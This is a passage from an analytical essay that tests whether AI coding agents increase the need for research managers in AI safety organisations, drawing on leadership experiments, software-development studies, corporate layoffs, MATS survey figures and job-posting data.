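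## Whether AI agents raise or lower the need for managers

The third step of Kidd's argument is that the effort needed to coordinate, supervise and develop people does not fall as fast as the effort needed for technical work. Nobody appears to have measured this in AI safety organisations, so all the evidence here comes from outside the field: a laboratory experiment on leadership, records of how software developers work, and companies that have cut managers. Most of it concerns software teams. Research teams may need more supervision than these cases suggest, because they often can't tell whether a result is right, whereas software teams can usually tell whether their product works.

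### Leading people and leading agents

Kidd advises Iterators to practise managing AI systems. Whether that would prepare them to manage people depends on how similar the two skills are. Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) tested this in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*. Each of the 249 leaders led six teams of people and six teams of AI agents running on GPT-4o. About half led the people first.

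Each team of a leader and three followers solved puzzles, such as finding out why a machine was faulty. Each member received eight clues, four common to the whole team and four private. Some clues ruled out an answer and others were irrelevant. Followers could exchange messages only with the leader, who had to draw out the private clues before time ran out. The leader then divided 100 per cent among five possible answers. If the clues ruled out three answers, the correct response was 50 per cent on each of the other two.

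Weidmann and colleagues assigned followers to leaders at random, so if a leader's teams kept doing better than their members' skills predicted, the leader was probably the cause. Leaders made a large difference. Those one standard deviation above average solved 53 per cent of the problems, while those one standard deviation below solved 10 per cent.

Leaders' scores with people and with agents correlated at 0.81 after correcting for noise in the scores, and at 0.67 before, where 1 would be a perfect match. Part of the match came from abilities that help with any puzzle of this kind, such as typing speed and logical reasoning. After Weidmann and colleagues removed their effect, the corrected correlation was 0.69 (confidence interval from 0.57 to 0.81). Squaring that gives 0.48, so the two kinds of leadership skill shared about half their variation.

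The successful leaders behaved in much the same way whether they led people or AI agents. They asked more questions, had more back-and-forth with followers and more often said "we" and "us". Writing more did not help. The clearest difference was that leaders who expressed more positive emotion did better with people, but this link was much weaker with agents.

The puzzles test whether a leader can find out what each person knows and put it together, which is one part of a research manager's job. A manager who asks good questions may learn, for example, that two fellows are stuck on the same problem. But the puzzles had known answers and required no subject knowledge, and each team solved only one. Leaders did not have to hire anyone, follow a project for months or tell somebody that their work was poor. The AI followers stood in for human teammates, which is a different job from writing and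 running code. Weidmann and colleagues have also not yet checked whether the scores predict success in real jobs.

The correlation also doesn't show that practice with agents makes anyone better at managing people. The best leaders may already have had both skills. If the skills do overlap, good managers would get more out of agents, which supports Kidd's argument by making them more valuable. But researchers who direct agents well would also be promising managers, which weakens the assumption in his fourth step that such people are scarce. Employers could look for them with a test like this one, which cost $23 per participant with AI followers, compared with $114 with human followers. Asking for volunteers would work less well, because the leaders who most overrated their own performance were also more eager to lead.

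### Copilot and the work of maintaining a project

An older study, *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024), suggests that AI reduces the need to coordinate. It looked at maintainers of popular open-source projects, who write code but also sort through bug reports, assign tasks and review other people's changes. The AI tool was GitHub Copilot, which in 2022 was an autocomplete program built on a GPT-3 model, so the study predates coding agents and is now mainly of historical interest.

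GitHub ranked projects by a secret formula and offered free Copilot access to maintainers of those above a cut-off. Hoffmann and colleagues compared maintainers just above the cut-off with those just below it. Maintainers could not manipulate their rank, and the two groups were otherwise much like each other, so a sudden difference between them at the cut-off is likely to come from the free access. Comparing everyone who used Copilot with everyone who did not would mislead, because keen programmers were probably more likely to try it.

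Free access to Copilot raised coding's share of developers' recorded activity by 5.4 percentage points, a relative rise of 12 per cent, and lowered project management's share by 10 points, a relative fall of 25 per cent. These are shares of actions on GitHub, such as uploading code or closing a bug report, not hours of work. Developers with free access worked with about 17 fewer people than the 22 or so that was normal without it. Hoffmann and colleagues think developers got answers from Copilot to questions they would otherwise have asked each other. The changes were largest in the first year and later settled at around 2.5 per cent for coding and 8 per cent for project management.

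The direction of the result is easier to believe than its size. Free access increased the share of developers who ever used Copilot by only about six percentage points. If free access changed nothing for everyone else, each extra user would have had to cut project management by more than 160 points to lower the average by ten, which is impossible. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that they missed some Copilot use, for example through company licences, but the missed use would have to be large to account for the gap.

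*The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* found that Copilot increased projects' code contributions by 5.9 per cent and the time spent on coordination by 8 per cent. Coordination can increase across a project even if each developer with Copilot asks colleagues for less help, because more people contribute code and somebody has to make their contributions fit together.

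### What piles up when agents write the code

When agents write code, the work that piles up is mostly review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year. Output was measured by the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that each engineer got accepted. Developers had unlimited use of commercial AI tools.

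By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025, and the company's total had risen 3.1-fold. The number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests to read. The company closed most of the gap with AI reviewers. The share of pull requests that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. Human reviewers also commented on far fewer of them. The company did not undo more changes than before, although that is a crude measure of quality.

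Starting to use AI raised the number of pull requests the company's managers wrote by about 86 per cent, compared with 27 to 42 per cent for engineers. The comparison included only 42 managers, and many had written little code before, so the large percentage may mean few extra pull requests. Still, managers swamped by coordinating the extra output would probably have coded less.

Not all of the extra code reaches users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked more than 100,000 GitHub developers and estimated the combined effect of autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents. Developers made 180 per cent more code changes, but worked on only 50 per cent more projects and published 30 per cent more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work that follows coding, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases.

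They put the elasticity of substitution between code and this later work at 0.25. An elasticity of 0 would mean that extra code is useless without extra human work, and the higher the elasticity, the more easily one can replace the other. If code and human work have equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

If both inputs start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21 per cent, and unlimited code raises it by only 26 per cent. Kwa's model of research at Anthropic assumes an elasticity of 1, so doubling the code raises output by 41 per cent and output has no ceiling. If safety research resembles commercial software in this respect, the people who do the later work are much scarcer than Kwa's model implies.

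That supports Kidd's view that the constraint moves away from coding, but the work that follows coding is mainly technical. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) leaves open how a company should organise itself to turn faster coding into faster releases. The suggested remedies include smaller code changes, AI systems that sort changes for review, and protected time for human reviewers, but not hiring more managers.

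### Companies that have cut managers

Many companies have reduced management while adopting AI. *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies* (Goldman, 2026) reports that 41 per cent of 15,000 professionals surveyed by the consulting firm Korn Ferry said their employer had trimmed management layers in the past year. That figure includes cuts made for any reason, and it doesn't show how many people each remaining manager now supervises.

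Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, is the clearest case of a company blaming AI for job cuts. In May 2026 it cut about 1,100 jobs, a fifth of its workforce, while reporting record revenue. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that most of the people who left were "measurers", which included middle managers and staff in finance, law and auditing. According to The Decoder, Prince argued that AI can now measure an organisation more precisely than the best employees could, but that if AI makes each engineer ten times more productive, a company should hire as many as possible. Cloudflare seems to have done this. The Next Web's *Cloudflare cut 1,100 jobs and then grew its engineering team* (2026) cites LinkedIn data showing that its number of engineers rose from 1,308 to 1,894 after the cuts.

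That is nearly the opposite of Kidd's forecast, since a company that uses coding agents heavily wanted more engineers and fewer managers. But this case doesn't show how much of the change was due to AI. Cloudflare's founders told staff that the cuts were "not a cost-cutting exercise", as The American Bazaar reported, but Prince also said that having fewer measurers left more money for areas that drive growth. Even a profitable company may cut one group to pay for another. And because "measurers" includes lawyers and auditors, we can't tell from Prince's account how many managers lost their jobs.

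Amazon cut even more jobs and gave a different reason. It eliminated 14,000 corporate posts in October 2025, mostly those of middle managers, and another 16,000 in January 2026. The two rounds removed nearly 10 per cent of its corporate workforce, according to ARY News' *Amazon axes 16,000 jobs as it pushes AI*. Andy Jassy, the chief executive, told investors that the first round was neither financially driven nor "even really AI-driven, not right now at least", Fortune (2025) reported. He called it a matter of culture, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted him as saying that Amazon had grown so fast that it ended up with "a lot more layers". ARY News, however, lists AI among the reasons Amazon gave in October, and says the company has admitted hiring too many people during the pandemic.

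If Jassy is right, safety organisations that are growing quickly could repeat Amazon's experience. A team that triples every year needs managers now, but in a few years it may have more layers of management than it wants, whatever happens to AI.

Employers' stated reasons for job cuts are weak evidence. AI was the most common stated cause of US job cuts in March and April 2026, according to Business Chief's *Cloudflare CEO*, but employers find it more comfortable to blame a new technology than to admit to bad planning. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) warns against treating reports of flatter companies as proof that AI has eliminated middle managers, since growth, restructuring and the wider economy can also flatten companies. Better evidence would come from comparing the number of managers before and after adoption at similar companies that adopted agents at different times.

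Companies were also flattening long before they had coding agents. *How many direct reports is too many?* (Leth, 2026) cites research in which the average number of people reporting to a chief executive rose from about five in the mid-1980s to nearly ten two decades later. In late 2024 the research firm Gartner predicted that by the end of 2026 a fifth of organisations would use AI to flatten their structure, removing more than half of their middle management posts (Meyer, 2026, *How AI-Native Companies Are Rebuilding the Management Function*). In June 2026 Goldman still described the change as far from mainstream, with the biggest reorganisations concentrated in technology companies.

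### More projects or smaller teams

Agents can raise the need for managers by letting an organisation run more projects at once, which gives it more to coordinate. They can also lower that need by letting fewer people do each project.

The second effect can be strong because the number of pairs of people who must communicate falls faster than the size of the team. A team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a ten-person project has 45. If three people with agents can do the same project, there are only three pairs. The team is then 70 per cent smaller and has 93 per cent fewer pairs.

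The small team also has less use for a coordinator. Ten people have 45 lines of communication between them, and a manager who passes information along can replace those with ten, one to each person. Three people have only three lines between them, so a manager who needs a line to each person doesn't reduce the number.

The agents need directing too. If each of the three people runs five agents, that adds 15 lines of communication, but each person manages only their own five. The agents may also need to share findings with each other. In Anthropic's experiments, they did this through a software forum.

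The effect on the whole organisation depends on what it does with the seven people it no longer needs on the project. The next table assumes that every project has a lead and that all the leads must coordinate with each other.

| Arrangement | People | Projects at once | Pairs within projects | Pairs of project leads | Total pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 10 | 1 | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| Agents, and the organisation shrinks | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
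| Agents, and it keeps its staff | 10 | 3 | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| No agents, and it triples its staff | 30 | 3 | 135 | 3 | 138 |
| Agents, and it triples its staff | 30 | 10 | 30 | 45 | 75 |

At any given size, the organisation has less to coordinate with agents than without them. But if it grows, most of the remaining coordination is between projects. With 30 people using agents, leads have to agree on who gets computing power, which projects depend on each other's results and whether two teams are doing the same experiment. This is work for a technical program manager, the job closest to Kidd's Amplifier. The example therefore supports a narrower version of his forecast, in which growing organisations need more people to coordinate across projects and fewer to coordinate within a single team.

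If the ten projects are unrelated, however, their leads may need hardly any coordination. Many safety projects are like this. For example, a fellow studying deception in small models seldom depends on one writing a policy report. The count also gives every pair equal weight and leaves out the hours a manager spends developing each person.

Economic models give another reason why managers might become scarce for a while. In these models, workers attempt problems and pass the ones they cannot solve to an expert. Suppose each worker attempts ten problems a week and passes on two, and an expert can solve 20 a week. The expert can then support ten workers. If agents let each worker attempt 20 problems, but a fifth still need the expert, each worker passes on four and the expert can support only five workers. If better agents later reduce the share that needs the expert to one in 20, each worker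 passes on only one and the expert can support 20 workers.

*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) derives the same pattern from a fuller model, in which spans of control first narrow and then widen as AI improves. A company that removes layers of management too early risks running short of people to handle exceptions and check quality. The software company that He and colleagues studied fits the pattern quite well, because the load on each reviewer doubled and AI then took over much of the reviewing. Kidd's forecast could be right about only the first phase.

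The person at the top of this model is an expert, though, so the model predicts a shortage of mentors, not research managers. An AI could also take the expert's place. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023), AI agents can be either the workers who attempt problems or the experts who solve the difficult ones.

### Which parts of a manager's job AI can do

Much of a manager's job is moving information around. Goldman lists scheduling meetings, tracking progress, gathering information and passing on updates among the tasks agents can now do. Andy Williamson, who runs a training company, told Goldman that a mid-level manager can spend about a third of the week in meetings, mostly to keep people in sync, and that software can do this work.

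His estimate is only an impression, but it can be used to roughly test Kidd's third step. If AI took over that entire third, a manager could do the remaining work for 1.5 times as many people or projects. In the earlier example of a project that is half coding, making the coding five times faster speeds up the project 1.67 times. AI would then speed up management almost as much as research, and the third step would be barely true.

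| Share of the manager's week that AI takes over | Managers needed if their work depends on the number of projects | Managers needed if it depends on the number of people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% more | No change |
| One-sixth | 39% more | 17% fewer |
| One-third | 11% more | 33% fewer |
| Half | 17% fewer | 50% fewer |

The table assumes that the number of researchers stays the same and that each finishes 1.67 times as many projects. Kidd's argument holds only if managers' work depends mainly on the number of projects and AI takes over well under half of that work. Both conditions seem possible for research managers, who read plans and comment on drafts for every project. People managers' work depends mainly on headcount, so AI would reduce the need for them unless the organisation grew.

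The management work that is hardest to hand over to AI agents depends on people telling a manager things they would not put in writing. An agent can read the code, experiment logs and project plan every morning, and will notice that a fellow has run no experiments for a week, but it may not find out that the fellow has stopped believing in the project and is afraid to tell the mentor. Staff will probably also want a person to be responsible for decisions such as ending a project, settling a dispute over first authorship, or dismissing an employee. In the leadership experiment, warmth was strongly linked to success only in human teams, which also suggests that some of a manager's effect on people comes from how the manager treats them.

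This part of the job may grow for a time as companies reorganise. Williamson expects that leading people through the fear of losing their jobs will become more valuable. Lee (2026) argues in *AI agents need middle managers too* that jobs built around moving and reconciling company information must change once that work takes little effort, but that agents also create work for middle managers.

It is less clear whether agents themselves need a manager. *Beyond Code Generation* points to tests in which coding agents did not automatically work well together. Yet in *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), telling one agent to act as coordinator did not reliably improve results, and teams of eight did about as well without one. *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026) compared several ways of organising agents to build software from scratch. In one, a project manager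 agent planned the work, assigned tasks and approved each round, but wrote no code. This method did best on two projects, a messaging app and a crowdsourcing site. But no method was best on every project, and the methods' average scores across all projects ranged only from 73.5 to 83.3.

These were well-defined programming tasks that agents could divide between them. A research project whose goal changes halfway through might benefit more from a coordinator. But an organisation that gives its agents the hierarchy it uses for people may be adding a layer of management they don't need.

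## What a research manager adds at MATS

MATS began using research managers in late 2023 and has since asked fellows and mentors how much the managers help. The answers are rough, but they are the closest thing the field has to a measurement of an Amplifier's value.

### The weekly work

Most of the job is conversation. Cameron Holmes, who spent ten years as a technical product manager in finance before joining MATS in London, describes it in *About my Job*. He met each fellow for about 30 minutes a week and spent roughly another hour per fellow on follow-up, though this varied. In the meetings they discussed how the fellow was coping, reviewed results, looked for flaws in the next experiment, set goals and worked out what to ask the mentor. Afterwards Holmes might comment on a draft, help with a job application or sort out a computing account.

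Fellows need different things from a research manager. Jeffrey Heninger, a former plasma physicist, told MATS that some want him to get into the details of their research, some want help scheduling tasks, and others mainly want to talk about the strain of an intensive programme. Avery Griffin, a former fellow who became a manager, had to work out within half an hour what a fellow was thinking but not saying. One fellow said that, while answering a manager's questions about what was slowing the work down, they realised they were almost constantly short of sleep.

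Holmes also tried to challenge fellows' plans, which came less naturally to him than supporting them. He warns that a manager who is too encouraging early in a project can leave a fellow running uninformative experiments.

### What the mentor no longer has to do

A MATS manager writes in *Advice for budding research managers coaches after 6 months* that, by default, mentor and fellow meet for 30 minutes a week and discuss only the research, while the research manager helps with everything else. MATS now tells applicants to expect at least an hour. Either way, the time is short, and a fellow who arrives knowing what to ask will get more out of it.

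MATS first tried research management with the mentor Ethan Perez. Until then it had offered fellows optional coaching, mostly on productivity. The coaches rarely met mentors, and two fellows with the same mentor might see different coaches, so shared problems were hard to spot. In the trial, one staff member asked each of Perez's fellows every week how the project was going, what was holding it up, how much computing power they needed and whether they had feedback for Perez. The staff member then sent Perez a summary. Perez said the summaries added "almost all of the value" of his own check-ins, and MATS made the arrangement standard in its winter 2023–24 programme.

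A manager can also hear things a mentor doesn't. Mentors' endorsements help decide who gets an extension, so fellows have a reason to hide difficulties from their mentors. One mentor switched from group to individual meetings after the manager passed on fellows' feedback. Another said small problems came up in the manager's weekly talks early enough to deal with at the next meeting. The same manager knew what MATS's required reports should look like, so the mentor could concentrate on their content.

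Research managers saved mentors a modest amount of time. Mentors estimated that they gained an average of 8.9 productive hours over ten weeks, with a median of four. One reason is that 57 per cent of mentors would probably not have given fellows the extra time themselves, so the manager often gave help that fellows would otherwise have gone without.

The time saved also did not let most mentors take on more people. Most had asked for more fellows than MATS gave them, and only 20 per cent said that another fellow would have cut into their time with the rest. MATS expected mentors' time to become a tighter limit in larger, better-funded cohorts. Employers reported a shortage of senior supervisors in late 2025, which suggests that mentors' time is more valuable now.

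### How much technical background the job needs

MATS's managers say the job takes some technical background, not just a friendly and supportive manner, and many of them have advanced degrees in subjects such as physics or computer science. The formal requirements are looser, since MATS asks for a degree or equivalent experience in science, engineering or the social sciences and treats machine learning engineering experience as a bonus. Managers can build on a strength in theory, engineering, management or communication, so one might help fellows become better engineers while another might help them present their results better.

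Holmes found that he could often help without understanding the research deeply. He could discuss "The Project With Alice" in the abstract and still get the fellow to think about priorities, collaboration and what they were unsure of. When he divided 15 points among the skills he brought to the job, he gave six to managing people, four to supervising research, three to managing projects and two to life coaching. *Advice for budding research managers coaches after 6 months* says that only the wish to help people seems innate, and that a newcomer can learn AI safety and management. Kidd thinks the technical side is the harder of the two to learn on the job.

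Of the mentors who had a research manager, 40 per cent suggested that managers should have more research experience. They could still find a less technical manager useful, and nearly all of them wanted to keep the one they had. But catching a flaw like the one in the lie-detecting probe takes some knowledge of experiments.

### The 18 per cent estimate

Daniel Filan, a senior research manager at MATS, put a number on the job's value in a post inviting people to apply for it. Fellows estimated on average that research management let them get 18 per cent more done. If a fellow produces one unit of work without a manager, a manager with six fellows adds

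6 × 0.18 = 1.08 units,

or slightly more than one extra fellow would. The break-even number of fellows is 1/0.18, or about 5.6. If the true gain is half as large, the manager adds only 0.54 of a fellow and needs about 11 fellows to break even.

Filan compares the manager with an average MATS fellow, but that fellow already has a manager and so produces 1.18 units by the same estimate. On that comparison, the manager is worth 1.08/1.18, or 0.92, of a fellow and would need to manage 6.6 fellows to match the output of one.

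The survey after the winter 2023–24 programme gave lower figures. Fellows reported accomplishing 14 per cent more on average, with a median of 10 per cent. They also estimated that they had gained an average of 21 productive hours over the ten weeks, which is about 5 per cent of the 400 hours in ten 40-hour weeks.

| Estimate | Gain per fellow | Value of a manager with six fellows | Fellows needed to break even |
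|---|---|---|---|
| Filan's figure | 18% | 1.08 | 5.6 |
| Winter 2023–24, average | 14% | 0.84 | 7.1 |
| Winter 2023–24, median | 10% | 0.60 | 10 |
| Half of Filan's figure | 9% | 0.54 | 11.1 |
| Winter 2023–24, average extra hours | 5.25% | 0.32 | 19 |

MATS considered the two survey questions functionally similar, yet the same fellows gave answers that differ by a factor of almost three. Some of the gap may be real, since a manager who talks a fellow out of a pointless experiment adds no working hours but makes the existing ones more useful. The gap also suggests that people find a manager's value hard to estimate.

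Filan himself thinks it plausible, but not obvious, that one can take the fellows' figures at face value. A fellow has to imagine the same ten weeks without a manager, and people are bad at this kind of guess. The developers in METR's study, for example, believed that AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. The fellows also knew their managers personally, so gratitude may push their figures up, while people rating a code editor have no such reason to be generous.

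A few very high answers can also raise an average a lot. One of Heninger's fellows commented under MATS's post that research management had improved their productivity and future outcomes by more than 100 per cent. If one fellow in six gains 100 per cent and the other five gain 2 per cent each, the average is 18 per cent. If the high answers are true, the average is still the right figure for total output, but most of the manager's value comes from helping a few people. The coaching that came before research management shows how skewed such answers can be. In summer 2023, MATS found that fellows valued it at $3,705 on average, but the median was $750.

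Filan's sum leaves out the benefit to mentors, and including it could nearly double a manager's estimated value. In the winter survey, MATS asked fellows and mentors how large a grant they would have accepted in place of research management. The 56 fellows' answers added up to about $96,000, and those of roughly 15 mentors to $88,000.

These answers add up to about $3,300 per fellow, or $19,700 for a manager with six fellows. MATS now advertises a salary in Berkeley that comes to between $25,000 and $34,600 over ten weeks, so by this rough comparison a manager would need eight to eleven fellows to cover it. But people were valuing the help they personally received, and many fellows were students who could use the cash. If a manager helps a fellow produce important safety research, most of the benefit goes to others.

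An extra fellow costs about as much as a manager. For a 12-week programme, MATS gives each fellow a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 for computing, and housing and meals. A manager's salary for 12 weeks is $30,000 to $41,500. The extra fellow also needs a mentor, so if mentors have no time left, a programme may do better to hire the manager, even if the manager is worth somewhat less than one fellow.

The gain depends on the fellow and on how much the mentor does. MATS reported that research management helped more in the 2024 extension, when fellows worked more independently and saw less of their mentors, than in the main programme. Some very independent fellows needed little of it, and some junior ones did not know how to use it. A single percentage for all fellows hides these differences. MATS could probably get more from the same managers by having them spend more time with fellows whose mentors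 are busy.

### New managers in Indian laboratories

Causal evidence has to come from other kinds of research, and there isn't much of it. According to the World Management Survey's *Management in Scientific Labs*, knowledge of how laboratories organise their work is largely anecdotal. The best study for this purpose is *Do Managers Matter?* (Choudhury, Khanna and Makridis, 2019), which followed 42 public laboratories in India from 1994 to 2006. Together the laboratories had about 12,500 scientific and technical staff, or roughly 300 each.

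In 1994 a new director general, Raghunath Mashelkar, took charge of all 42 laboratories and wanted them to patent inventions and license them to multinational companies. Scientists would share 40 per cent of the licensing revenue. Many laboratory heads disagreed because they feared becoming "labs on rent" to foreign companies. They also controlled the money for equipment, so an ambitious scientist under one of them could do little to act on the new incentive.

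Mashelkar could replace a laboratory's head only when that person finished a six-year term or turned 60, and he eventually did so at 36 laboratories. Because the rules fixed the dates, doing well did not get a laboratory a new head sooner. Choudhury and colleagues could therefore compare laboratories that already had a new head with those still waiting, after adjusting for lasting differences between laboratories and trends that affected all of them.

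They report that a new head raised the number of patents filed abroad by 58 per cent and licensing revenue from multinationals by 75 per cent. These figures are coefficients from a regression on logarithms, and the exact rises are about 79 and 112 per cent. Both are uncertain, and the plausible range for patents runs from almost no effect to a tripling. They also depend on timing. The effect on patents is for the year after the change of head, and a year later it is smaller and not statistically significant. Individual scientists published 11 per cent more articles and had 10 per cent more co-authors, so the push for patents does not seem to have come at the expense of other research.

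The study is good evidence that the person in charge can hold research back. It is much weaker evidence for the value of management skill, because Mashelkar appointed only people who agreed with his reform. Choudhury and colleagues found no significant effect when a laboratory changed heads a second time. If skilled management had caused the initial jump, some later changes might have helped too, although a second new head who was only as good as the first would also have shown no effect. Part of the jump may have come from work that was already finished. One scientist told Choudhury's team that the new leaders "immediately unlocked" possible patents that had been sitting on the bench.

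The heads also had a very different job from a research manager at MATS, and were closer to its mentors. They were senior scientists with an average of 112 publications, and they decided which projects got money. A MATS manager doesn't have that power and can't remove an obstacle of that size, so the 58 per cent is weak evidence on whether 18 per cent is right. A trial could provide better evidence. The AEA RCT Registry's *Evaluating the Impact of Management and Leadership Training for PIs* describes a pilot that offers heads of laboratories online training in skills such as delegation, coaching and handling conflict, but they too are people who direct research.

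### What agents change

Suppose agents double every fellow's output and research management still raises it by 18 per cent. A manager with six fellows then adds 2.16 units of work instead of 1.08, but one more fellow also adds two units instead of one, so the manager is still worth 1.08 fellows. MATS therefore has no new reason to prefer managers. Automation raises their relative value only if it increases the percentage gain from management, the number of fellows each manager can support, or the scarcity of managers.

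The percentage gain could rise if managers save time mainly on work that agents don't speed up. In the earlier example, a project takes 20 weeks and half of it is coding. If it would have taken 23.6 weeks without a manager, the gain is 18 per cent. Agents that make coding five times faster cut the managed project to 12 weeks. The manager's gain then depends on whether the 3.6 weeks saved were coding or other work.

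| Situation | Weeks with a manager | Weeks the manager saves | Gain | Value with six fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 20 | 3.6 | 18% | 1.08 |
| Agents, and the manager saves time only on other work | 12 | 3.6 | 30% | 1.80 |
| Agents, and half of the manager's saving was on coding | 12 | 2.16 | 18% | 1.08 |
| Agents, and AI also takes over two-thirds of the manager's help with other work | 12 | 1.2 | 10% | 0.60 |

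The second row is the best case for Kidd. It is somewhat plausible because managers at MATS mostly help with planning, motivation, writing and relations with mentors. But an AI can already criticise a plan or comment on a draft at any hour, which moves the result towards the last row. Workplace Insight's *AI turns out to be an effective administrator for academics* (2024) describes a study by Maximilian Koehler and Henry Sauermann of research projects in which AI managed the people doing tasks such as data collection. Koehler and Sauermann suggest that AI can match human managers and may surpass them. The personal side of the job is harder to hand over to an AI, so the gain may rise for fellows who need personal help and fall for those who mainly need a plan and a deadline.

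The number of fellows per manager looks easier to increase. Six fellows take nine hours a week at Holmes's hour and a half each. Managers spend the rest of their time with mentors and on MATS's own projects, such as planning events or improving its systems. If AI halved the follow-up work, a manager could support nine fellows in the same nine hours. At the same percentage gain per fellow, that manager would be worth 1.62 fellows.

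Other jobs already involve larger groups. MATS's *Senior Research Manager*, a job advertisement from December 2025, describes a team that has three or four research managers and supports roughly 20 to 64 fellows, or five to 16 per manager if there are four. A research manager at GovAI, which runs fellowships on AI governance, looks after around ten fellows. The advertisement *Research Manager, AI Governance* gives 8 to 14 for a part-time job in London. *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract* describes three-month jobs in which one manager covers five research groups, or 15 to 20 fellows.

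Each fellow may gain less from a manager who has more fellows. *What makes for good research managers mentors and leaders* advises managers to fit their support to each researcher's temperament, project and tolerance for stress, which is harder with 18 people than with six. Still, a manager who raises the output of 18 fellows by 6 per cent adds as much as one who raises the output of six fellows by 18 per cent. None of these programmes seems to have published the comparison that would settle this.

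If each manager supported more fellows, each would be worth more but, contrary to Kidd's forecast, MATS would need fewer of them. A cohort of 120 fellows needs 20 managers if each supports six fellows, but only 14 if each supports nine.

A shortage of managers matters because having a manager at all helps a fellow more than extra hours with that manager. In the winter 2023–24 survey, all but one of the mentors who answered were satisfied with how much time their manager spent with their group, so more managers would probably have added little then. AI agents could create a shortage by letting fellowships expand faster than they can find managers. Agents could also draw managers back into research. The manager who wrote *Advice for budding research managers coaches after 6 months* dislikes software engineering, but thinks Claude Code is almost good enough that this won't matter, and may one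 day use agents to do research.

Short contracts could quickly ease a shortage of research managers, since a researcher between jobs can manage several groups for three months without giving up a research career. But the people best suited to this already know how research projects go wrong, and AI agents are making their time more valuable in research too.

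## The shortage of applicants and the Generator Residency

The fourth step of Kidd's argument is that good managers are scarce and take a long time to develop. Management posts at AI safety organisations do stay open for months, even though some attract hundreds of applicants. There may be plenty of people who can manage but few who meet these employers' particular requirements.

### The case for a shortage

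Kairos runs training programmes for newcomers to AI safety, and Constellation runs a shared office for the field in Berkeley. In April 2026 they argued in *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* that the field lacks generalists, by which they mean programme managers, chiefs of staff, founders, and people who run organisations, events and training. Kidd's Amplifiers are only part of this group, since an events organiser may have little to do with research.

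Their evidence comes from two years of running programmes, their own hiring, and conversations with about 30 leaders in the field. They report that research posts often attract dozens of qualified applicants. Other posts may attract hundreds of applications, but often only 0 to 5 come from qualified people, meaning people who are competent, strongly committed to the mission and familiar with AI safety. They did not name the organisations, so outsiders can't check these numbers.

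Kairos and Constellation mainly blame the shortage on a lack of training. They expect about 20 research fellowships to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, and about seven other programmes to train around 300. A would-be researcher can take an introductory course, do a supervised project, join MATS and then look for a junior post, whereas a would-be generalist usually runs a university group and hopes for a job offer. Employers won't trust untested juniors with important work, and would-be generalists have nowhere to prove themselves first.

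The counts are rough, and someone who goes through SPAR (Kairos's research programme) and then MATS in the same year may be counted twice. The seven other programmes cover journalism, communications, policy, founding organisations and organising university groups, so hardly any of the 300 are preparing for the jobs Kidd has in mind.

Kairos and Constellation call generalists "the binding constraint" but decline to say whether generalists have more impact than researchers. Calling them the binding constraint comes close to saying that they do, because relaxing a binding constraint raises output most. They also say that extra researchers now add less than they used to, especially outside the top tenth, because the field has more good ideas than it can carry out. This seems to contradict the view that research taste is the scarce input, though both could be true if the field has plenty of ideas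 for programmes and policies but few good ones for experiments.

AI plays only a small part in their argument. They think it may take over safety research sooner than most other work, but they put more weight on the lack of training and on an expected rise in funding. So even if they are right about the shortage, they give little support to Kidd's explanation of it. They are also not fully independent of him, since Kidd told Haimes that he had advised the people who took over SPAR. And because they were announcing a programme for generalists, they had a reason to stress the shortage.

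### What employers advertise

Fellowship numbers alone don't show a shortage, because the field employs far more researchers than generalists. Job advertisements are a better guide to what employers lack. Zurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) found 1,571 postings that required research skills, 512 that required management and 702 that required operations. Of these, 153 required both management and operations, so 1,061 required at least one.

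| Measure | Research | Other work | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in training programmes, 2026 | 2,000–2,500 | About 300 | 7 or 8 to 1 |
| People working in the field | A few thousand | A few hundred | Roughly 10 to 1 |
| Job postings, March 2023 to March 2026 | 1,571 | 1,061 (management or operations) | 1.5 to 1 |

Research makes up no larger a share of the programmes than of the field's workforce, but a much larger share than it does of the field's vacancies. The comparison with vacancies supports Kairos and Constellation's argument better than their own comparison does. However, the categories don't match exactly, and the operations tag included strategy jobs until mid-2024. A field also needs fewer programmes for managers, because they can learn much of the job in other industries.

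Most management vacancies do not seem to require both of Kidd's "two bullseyes". Only 29 per cent of the management postings also had the research tag. Among 349 leadership posts, such as directors and heads of department, 52 per cent needed management skills and fewer than 9 per cent needed research. Zurek concluded that turning researchers into leaders is probably not the way to fill these posts. But the job board tags only the most important skills, so some posts without the research tag may still require an understanding of research.

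Recent vacancies are mostly for experienced people. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covers 69 jobs that eight organisations were advertising on 17 June. Of these, 46 per cent had a senior title and 6 per cent were open to people early in their careers. Only 11 stated a minimum for experience, and the median minimum was four years. The snapshot doesn't separate managers from researchers, so it could reflect the shortage of senior researchers that MATS found in late 2025 as easily as a shortage of managers.

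Better evidence would be how long management and research posts stay open at the same organisations, and whether the difference between the two grows as teams adopt AI agents.

### The Generator Residency's first cohort

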